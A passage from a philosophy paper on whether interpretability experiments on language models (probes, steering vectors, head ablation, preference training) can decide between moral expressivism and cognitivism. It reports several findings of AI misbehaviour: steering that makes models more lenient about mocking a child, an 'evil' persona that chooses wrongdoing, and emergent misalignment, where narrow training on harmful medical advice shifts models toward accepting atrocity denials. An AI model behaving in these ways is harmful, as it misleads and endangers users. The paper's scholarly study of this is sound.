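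The researchers gave each phrase to 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, followed by "is morally" or just "is", and measured how much more likely the next word was to be positive than negative. They then tested the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each pair of phrases, they copied one head's output from the better phrase to the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. They divided this change by the total for all heads to get that head's share of the effect.

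Liga and colleagues chose ten heads in each model because they affected moral answers, but these heads also affected answers about every other kind of norm tested. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. When Liga and colleagues disabled the heads, the models lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of their preference for the better phrase, and the loss was at least as large on the other norms as on moral ones. On descriptions of conduct from ETHICS, the collection that Ying and colleagues used, disabling the heads removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

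Morality did make a small contribution of its own. Liga and colleagues removed a direction associated with words for morality from the eight smaller models. In seven of them, the preference for the better moral phrase fell by 2 to 11 percent, more than the preference on other pairs did.

This is evidence for a shared way of evaluating things, but not for a shared way of believing them. The pairs about evidence concern whether someone reasoned well, not whether a claim such as "Paris is in France" is true. An expressivist who explains all judgments about what to do as plans could welcome a common circuit for morality and prudence, and so could a cognitivist who thinks both kinds of judgment attribute goodness.

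Liga and colleagues also found one direction that made every kind of judgment more positive, including judgments of the worse phrase in each pair. Pushing a model along this direction makes it more lenient about mocking a child. We would expect this if the direction represents valence rather than assent, although a general bias towards positive words would look the same. When they had the models choose between the two phrases, labelled A and B, disabling the ten heads weakened the preference more than disabling any random set of heads did, but only in about half of the models. The link between verdicts and choices therefore needs to be measured separately in each model.

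### Test one: shift the preference and read the verdict

The most direct test is to increase a model's preference for an act and check whether it still classifies the act as wrong. Gilg and colleagues steered the model's activations on the words that described a task. A researcher could similarly add the preference vector only to the activations on the words "Lying to the jury" in a sentence.

Let L(s) be the log-odds that the model accepts sentence s, read from neutral letters whose meanings the researcher swaps between trials. Define a moral margin and a factual one:

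M = L("Lying to the jury is wrong") − L("Lying to the jury is fine")

F = L("Lying to the jury is a crime") − L("Lying to the jury is legal")

"A crime" is useful because it sounds as bad as "wrong", but whether it applies depends on the law. A full experiment would need many acts and several factual pairs for each, including some pairs without a negative tone. The model's initial confidence in the moral and factual sentences should also be equal.

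In an invented example, the model begins with log-odds of 3 and −3 in both pairs, so both margins are 6. After the push, the moral log-odds are 1 and −1 and the factual ones are 2.5 and −2.5. The moral margin has fallen by 4 and the factual margin by 1, so 3 points of the change are specific to the moral verdict. A push that made the model more inclined to agree with everything might instead raise all four starting values by 1, which would leave both margins at 6.

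| Choices about lying | Moral margin | Factual margin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Falls | Holds | What expressivists expect |
| Change | Holds | Holds | What externalist cognitivists expect |
| Change | Falls | Falls as much | Wishful thinking, or a vector that carries more than preference |
| Do not change | Any result | Any result | The push failed, so there was no test |

The row about wishful thinking describes a real danger, because the vector already separates true statements from false ones. The researcher should first remove the part of the vector that predicts factual truth, then check whether the rest still changes choices. Random vectors of the same size provide another control. The push might also work by changing a belief about consequences, such as whether the lie will send an innocent person to prison. The researcher would catch this by stating the consequences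 in the prompt and asking about them afterwards.

Even then, a negative result would not count equally against every expressivist. For Gibbard, the relevant attitude is a plan, and a person can keep a plan not to lie even when tempted. The researcher should therefore also ask the model what it would do in the witness's place, in several imagined situations. If the push changes which tasks the model picks but not those plans, Gibbard would expect the verdicts to stay the same too.

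A simpler version of the test needs no steering. Gemma's representation of harmful replies became favourable when it played the evil character, so one can ask that character about the four jury sentences. If the character chooses to lie and still accepts that lying is wrong, it behaves like an amoralist. An expressivist can borrow Hare's reply and say that the character only knows what other people call wrong. A defender of deferred internalism can add that it learned the word "wrong" from people who mostly did care whether they did wrong. These replies have less force against the steering experiment because it doesn't prompt the model to play someone who enjoys doing wrong.

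### Test two: train a preference and hold the facts fixed

Steering lasts for one run and may push activations into states that never occur naturally. Training gives a model a preference that it carries into other tasks. Jiang and colleagues provide a template for this approach. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes one response in a pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred word had the highest score on the value axis in 21 percent of trials before training and 36.2 percent afterwards.

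A moral version should use a preference about something on which reasonable people differ. Suppose a town can allocate places at a popular school by lottery or by interview, and a written description fixes the facts about both. Half of the copies learn to choose tasks that help run the lottery, such as designing the tickets, and the other half learn to choose tasks that help with the interviews. The training text contains no moral words and no claims about how either method works. Then every copy answers moral questions, such as whether the lottery is unfair, and equally uncertain factual ones, such as whether it makes children travel further. Since half of the copies prefer each method, any difference between the methods themselves cancels out.

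An expressivist expects the moral answers to shift towards the trained preference while the factual answers stay the same. An externalist expects the model to prefer running lotteries but judge them as it did before. If both kinds of answer shift together, training has probably produced a general bias. Jiang and colleagues found something like that. When they told the trained models to use the preferred word for names in computer code, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as if they were more confident. Comparing "The lottery is unfair" with "The lottery is fair" would help detect such a bias, since both sentences mention the lottery.

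Liking grapefruit is different from judging it morally right. Expressivists usually have in mind a more demanding attitude that also covers what other people do. A second group of copies could therefore learn to favour responses that urge others to use a lottery and discourage them from interviewing. If moral verdicts changed only in this group, expressivists could reasonably say that the experiment had found the attitude they had in mind.

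A cognitivist could reasonably reply that rewarding the model for promoting lotteries may also teach it that its developers, or people in general, approve of them, and that it could take this approval as evidence that lotteries are fair. The researcher should therefore ask the copies what most people think of each method. If those answers also changed, the new verdict may have come from a new belief about public opinion rather than from the preference.

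### Test three: remove the truth directions and examine the remainder

Ying and colleagues deleted shared truth directions one at a time and found that probes for a single domain still worked. One could repeat this with a large collection of sentences like the four about the jury, removing directions until factual probes no longer transfer. One could then train a new probe on the moral sentences and test whether its scores follow the model's preferences.

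A careless version of this test would find nothing even if expressivism were true. Suppose the model dislikes lying to the jury and likes telling it the truth. Its preference then matches the valence of the act, which is uncorrelated with assent across the four jury sentences. The correlation appears only when we separate the sentences by their moral word:

| Moral word | Acts, in order | Preference for the act | Assent | Correlation |
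|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | Lying, telling the truth | −, + | +, − | −1 |
| "fine" or "right" | Lying, telling the truth | −, + | −, + | +1 |

If moral verdicts depend on preferences, an attractive act should lower the remaining moral score for "is wrong" and raise it for "is fine". This change of sign is better evidence of dependence than the angle between two directions.

Such a correlation could still arise because developers trained the assistant both to avoid lying and to call lying wrong. The test should therefore use acts for which liking and approval differ, such as doing tedious work for a good cause or designing an ingenious puzzle to cheat its players. If expressivists are right, then among acts the model judges equally wrong, those it likes more should get a lower score for "is wrong". Cognitivists who separate judgment from motivation expect no such difference.

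Each factual domain has its own leftover directions, so the researcher should put logical and definitional sentences through the same steps. The comparison should also include sentences about prudence, etiquette and aesthetics. If the leftover directions followed preference for all of these norms but not for facts, the result would fit an expressivist account of evaluation in general. The moral leftover directions may also just reflect topic. Liga and colleagues wrote matched phrases, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" and "your own seatbelt". Disabling neurons they had picked out as specific to morality weakened the verdicts on both phrases about equally, although only the one about the child is mainly a moral matter.

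### Applying the standards for belief

None of the three tests directly establishes whether a moral verdict is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) help somewhat, though each applies less well to moral sentences than to factual ones.

Accuracy is the hardest criterion to apply to moral claims. Herrmann and Levinstein want to test it on settled questions, because we can't say what a well-informed model ought to believe about unsettled ones. They exclude disputed claims about free will and economics, and the same reasoning would exclude much of ethics. On the undisputed verdicts that remain, we can't distinguish a model that tracks moral truth from one that tracks what most people in its training data accept. Researchers can test coherence even on disputed moral questions, because they don't need to know the right answers. But Gibbard's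 and Schroeder's logics lead us to expect coherence from attitudes too, so it wouldn't distinguish them from beliefs.

Uniformity is a more useful criterion. If a model stores truth along one direction for cities and along the reverse of that direction for plants, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two schemes, because a reader would have to know the subject to decode the answer. The same reasoning applies to personas. The preference vector's evaluation of true statements reverses when the model plays a liar, so it poorly represents what the model believes about them. A direction for moral assent that reversed along with the model's preferences would fail in the same way, while one that kept its sign under the evil persona would look more like belief.

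The standard of use suggests a sharper test. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, though the two will act on them differently. Suppose we push a model's representation of an act towards "wrong". If that representation is a belief, the ordinary assistant should become less likely to choose the act, and a character who seeks out wrongdoing should become more likely to choose it. If it is a preference, the push should shift both their choices in the same direction. Gilg and colleagues' vector worked the same way for all six personas they steered, including the evil one. Pushing in favour of a task raised the chance of choosing it from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average. A direction for moral verdicts that had opposite effects on the assistant and the evil character would behave like a belief rather than a preference.

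Another mark of belief is that it responds to evidence, but moral judgment may be a special case. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, points out that we readily accept a reliable person's word about how much a tax will raise, while many of us think we should ask for reasons before accepting that the tax is wrong. Hills argues that such a judgment can still be a belief in a broad sense, because it represents the world and we use it in reasoning. So it would not be evidence for noncognitivism if a model's moral verdicts changed when the prompt gave good reasons but not when it said only that experts think the act is wrong.

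### Which views the tests can separate

Many cognitivists are internalists, and some of them also expect verdicts to move with preferences. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, defines the combined position as the view that anyone who believes an act is right will have some motivation to do it. The versions that Björklund and colleagues survey disagree about which way the influence runs:

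| View | If the preference changes, does the verdict? | If the verdict changes, does the preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | Yes, because the attitude is the judgment or part of it | Yes |
| Smith: moral judgments are beliefs about what we have reason to do | No | Yes, in a rational agent |
| John McDowell: to see fully what is right is also to be moved by it | Yes, because someone left cold has not fully seen it | Yes |
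| Simple speaker relativism: "good" refers to a property the speaker likes acts to have | Yes, because the word now refers to something else | Yes |
| Jon Tresan: a belief counts as moral only if such beliefs motivate people in the community | Not for one individual | Not for one individual |
| Externalist cognitivism | No | Only in someone who wants to do what is right |

Tresan's view shows that a necessary connection between moral belief and motivation may reveal little about the belief itself. Every planet orbits a star, but only because we don't call anything a planet unless it does. Similarly, moral beliefs might always come with motivation in the community only because we wouldn't otherwise call them moral. Each one could still be an ordinary belief that doesn't motivate anyone by itself.

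The first two tests address the middle column. For the right-hand column, researchers could give a model a new reason to think an act wrong, confirm that its verdict changed, and check whether it became less inclined to choose the act. If both happen, the result is consistent with expressivism, McDowell's view and speaker relativism, and the last two are forms of cognitivism. The third test is weaker on this point because a correlation between verdicts and preferences does not show which produced the other.

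The tests could still shift the odds far more than the overlap did. Suppose that a specifically moral change in the first test has a probability of 0.8 under expressivism, 0.8 under the cognitivist views that answer yes in the middle column, and 0.2 under the other cognitivist views. If the first group makes up a quarter of cognitivism, the probability under cognitivism as a whole is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. Finding the change would favour expressivism by 0.8/0.35, or about 2.3 to 1. Finding no change would favour cognitivism by 0.65/0.2, or about 3.3 to 1. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but both likelihood ratios are much higher than the 1.06 for the overlap. Finding the change would also raise the share of cognitivism held by views like McDowell's and speaker relativism from 25 to 57 percent.

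## Deciding whose moral judgment the result describes

When a chatbot writes "Lying to the jury is wrong", it isn't obvious who is making the judgment. It could be the people whose text the model learned from, the character the model is playing, or the model itself. A novelist can write a convincing speech in defence of perjury, and the speech may tell us a good deal about the character and about lawyers, but little about the novelist's own opinion. An argument from a model's activations to a theory of moral judgment needs something different in each case:

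| Whose judgment | What the argument needs |
|---|---|
| The people who wrote the text | The structure comes from their text, and the text would have been different if moral judgments were another kind of mental state |
| The character | The character's verdicts amount to more than the model's knowledge of what such a character would say |
| The model | The model has beliefs, or has attitudes that it can express |

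### The people who wrote the text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then post-train it, using chosen replies and ratings, to turn it into an assistant. If moral structure appeared only in post-training, it would reflect the developers' choices and give little evidence of how people in general think or talk.

Probes can detect moral distinctions very early in pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested 37 saved copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, from its first 36,000 training steps. By about step 1,000, probes could tell sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman", which takes little more than detecting the word "betrayed". A harder set kept the verb and changed the circumstances, such as whether a woman lied to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate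 him. Probes could separate these by about step 5,000, when the model had been trained on roughly half a percent as much text as the finished version. Probes trained on three kinds of contrast, such as motive and consequence, also worked on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by the same author, tracked the directions for six kinds of moral concern through the same 37 copies. The average cosine similarity between these directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then gradually fell to 0.29. The model seems to first develop something common to all moral topics, then separate them slightly.

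Post-training adjusts this structure in ways that depend on the developer. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They built directions for five kinds of moral concern by contrasting moral violations with breaches of convention, then tested these directions on human-labelled Reddit posts. All five directions already worked in all seven pretrained models. Post-training strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and the sanctity direction in Mistral-7B, but weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B. The shared evaluation heads that Liga and colleagues found were also present before and after post-training.

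Verdicts on disputed questions may have a different source. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' stances on topics such as abortion through post-training. Training on example replies set the stances, and later training on ratings of competing replies hardly changed them, at least with two popular public datasets. A model may therefore get its moral concepts from millions of writers and its opinion on abortion from whoever chose the example replies. To support conclusions about people, the four jury sentences should be run on a pretrained model. Ying and colleagues' main experiments used a post-trained one.

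These studies measured moral subject matter or the goodness of acts, not assent. But even a clean result about assent in a pretrained model would not meet the other requirement in the table. Realists and quasi-realists make the same predictions about how people use moral words, so a model that has learned this use from text inherits the ambiguity between the two views.

Text also describes what people do, so we could have a pretrained model continue stories in which someone judges an act wrong, and count how often that person does it anyway. The count would reflect storytelling more than motivation, because stories over-represent people who do what they judge wrong. Even a low count wouldn't be evidence against externalism, since externalists also expect most people to refrain, given that most people want to do what is right.

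### The character in the conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If so, a moral verdict in a conversation belongs primarily to that entity, and a single model could support thousands of such entities with conflicting moral views.

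In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how much playing a role changes a model's representation of truth. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected falsehoods the character would have believed and others on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They scored both kinds with a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's factual sentences.

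A description in the prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time. The probe's scores for the character's false beliefs fell less than its scores for other falsehoods, but they stayed on the false side. Training on 300 replies in character raised the scores for the false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average falsehood and 1 the average truth. When a user objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained model defended the character's false belief only 14 percent of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. A more intensive method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62 percent of the time.

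Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would endorse from those the character would reject. It was 95.2 percent accurate, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. Ying and colleagues showed that the ordinary cosine can be misleading, but here the truth probe's scores are consistent with it. The average score was +0.41 for truths the character would have accepted, −1.10 for endorsed falsehoods and −0.97 for rejected ones, so the probe did not score endorsed falsehoods as any truer than rejected ones. It is less clear what the endorsement probe detects. Discarded scientific theories may read differently from made-up claims, and a probe could learn that difference without representing anyone's point of view.

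These statements were nearly all factual, because the instructions for writing them excluded subjective or debatable claims. For a moral version, a researcher could have a model play Aristotle, who thought that the sun orbits the earth and defended slavery. The researcher could then apply the factual truth probe to "The sun orbits the earth" and "Slavery is acceptable". If the probe still classified both as false, the model would only be performing these views. If the probe now classified only the claim about slavery as true, the model's moral verdicts would depend on the role in a way that its factual ones do not. That could happen, given that Gilg and colleagues' preference vector reversed under an evil persona. Expressivists would welcome this result, since a role brings its own aims and dislikes, but relativists would expect it too.

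The choice of claims matters because Kozlowski and colleagues' political prompts changed their probes' outputs mainly on contested material. The false beliefs in the role-play study concern settled matters, so a fair comparison would use settled moral questions, such as slavery.

One kind of training did change the truth representation more. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues took models trained on harmful medical advice and measured how far various falsehoods moved towards "true". The moral items were pairs such as "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally wrong" and the same sentence with "acceptable" in place of "wrong". Their table lists the "acceptable" version as the falsehood.

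| Falsehoods | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Undisputed moral verdicts, reversed | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The reversed moral verdicts moved slightly more than the simple facts. But the largest change was in denials of atrocities, which are factual claims. If a judgment's dependence on character showed that it was an attitude, Holocaust denial would be less of a belief than the view that torturing animals is acceptable. The pattern is easier to explain as a change in which claims the model accepts, with the biggest effect on those a malicious writer would make.

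### Whether the model has beliefs or desires

The third possibility is that the result describes the model's own moral judgment. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) approach the question of whether models have beliefs and desires by asking whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They answer yes to the first part, after checking models against five philosophical accounts of representation. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent, although nobody had told the model that there was a board. They are tentative about the second part, which is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals. They found its behaviour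 in games suggestive but not decisive.

The second part matters more to expressivists, because a model without stable dispositions has no disapproval to express. But it matters to cognitivists too. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, nearly every theory explains belief, as well as desire, partly by dispositions to act. If models lacked such dispositions, they would have no moral or factual beliefs either.

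The evidence on dispositions has grown since 2024, notably the finding that a measured preference predicts which tasks Gemma and Qwen choose. The answer may also depend on what we count as the model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, holds that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. On this view, we need fewer caveats when we talk about belief as the system around the model becomes more sophisticated.

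Interpretationists have a less demanding standard. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes their view this way: people have beliefs and desires because attributing these states to them explains their actual and possible behaviour well, whatever goes on inside them. Chalmers borrows this standard without endorsing it as a theory of belief. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" that Paris is in France if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing this. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that this definition is a stipulation. It lets us talk about what a model takes to be true while leaving open whether the model really believes anything.

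Chalmers and Blackburn use "quasi-" differently. Chalmers's term is "quasi-belief", and a quasi-belief can be about Paris or about whether lying is wrong. Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to show that people who judge lying wrong are entitled to say they believe it, without adding "quasi-". A model could therefore have a quasi-belief that lying is wrong even if every human moral judgment were a non-cognitive attitude.

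Interpretation also doesn't settle which kind of state a moral verdict is. Suppose a model calls lying wrong and avoids lying. We could credit it with a quasi-belief that lying is wrong and a quasi-desire to avoid wrongdoing, or equally with a single state, quasi-disapproval of lying. The first reading is cognitivist and the second is non-cognitivist, so the original dispute recurs for quasi-states.

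### Testing "mechanical expressivism"

Dogkas (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, applies expressivism to language models directly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A realist moral judgment requires a causal connection to moral facts.
2. Language models only manipulate symbols according to statistical patterns, without understanding them, so they have no such connection.
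3. They therefore neither track moral truths nor hold moral beliefs.
4. Their moral sentences instead express attitudes, which are "not its own" in the case of any given model but averages of the human attitudes in its training text.

The third step goes too far because a mind can have moral beliefs without tracking moral facts, as error theorists say we all do.

If the second step worked, it would also apply to geography, because a system that understands none of its symbols has no more belief about Paris than about lying. The step would undermine the inference from overlap to moral belief, but not for a reason specific to morality, and we would need a "mechanical expressivism" about capital cities too. The step is also doubtful. Dogkas supports it partly with the description of models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together without reference to meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein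 reply that a system trained to predict words can still represent the world, and the Othello model is an example.

The fourth step has a separate problem, because to express an attitude is normally to have it, or at least to present oneself as having it. A court interpreter who translates a witness's "He is a disgrace!" passes on the witness's contempt without expressing any. On Dogkas's account, a model is like an interpreter who reports the average opinion of millions of witnesses. A state that tracks what people on average disapprove of can be accurate or inaccurate, so it looks like a belief about public opinion. That is closer to subjectivism, a form of cognitivism, than to expressivism.

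Models can keep opposed views from their training text separate instead of simply averaging them. Kozlowski and colleagues, for example, used prompts to draw two opposed outlooks from the same model. If half the writers in the training text approve of an act with a strength of 90 out of 100 and the other half with a strength of 10, the average is 50, which describes none of them.

Expressivism could still apply to models if we changed where it locates the attitude. One option is the community of speakers. "Wrong" would get its meaning from the attitudes people use it to express, and a model could use the word with that meaning without having any such attitude. Its sentences would then be meaningful but would not be moral judgments, so we could not learn from its activations what moral judgments are. Another option is the character the model plays, if that character is stable enough to have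 attitudes. The third is the model itself, which would need states that guide its choices as disapproval guides ours. Those states could be the model's own even if it learned them from people, just as children's disapproval of lying is their own even though they learn it from their parents.

### What would make a morality the model's own

Shang Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI system has its own ethics if it can work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intends to act on them, and can examine them and revise them when they conflict. For comparison, Lu notes that people explained Deep Blue's chess by its search and the rules its designers supplied, whereas AlphaGo developed Go strategies that professional players later studied.

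Lu thinks that current language models meet none of the conditions, and that they fail the first because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word. But that describes a model's output and leaves open what the model computes to produce it. Researchers could test whether a model can revise its principles by showing it two of its own verdicts that conflict, asking for a principle that resolves the conflict, and checking whether it applies that principle to new cases, including some where the principle gives an unwelcome answer.

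The test does not require consciousness, feelings, beliefs or desires, so a system could pass it and have a morality of its own without having either of the states that cognitivists and noncognitivists argue about. Lu allows that the familiar theories, developed for human beings, may need substantial revision before they apply to AI. To make the inference from shared representations, we would therefore have to show that the model has both beliefs and attitudes, as well as that the moral verdict is its own, because otherwise we cannot ask whether its moral judgments are beliefs or attitudes.
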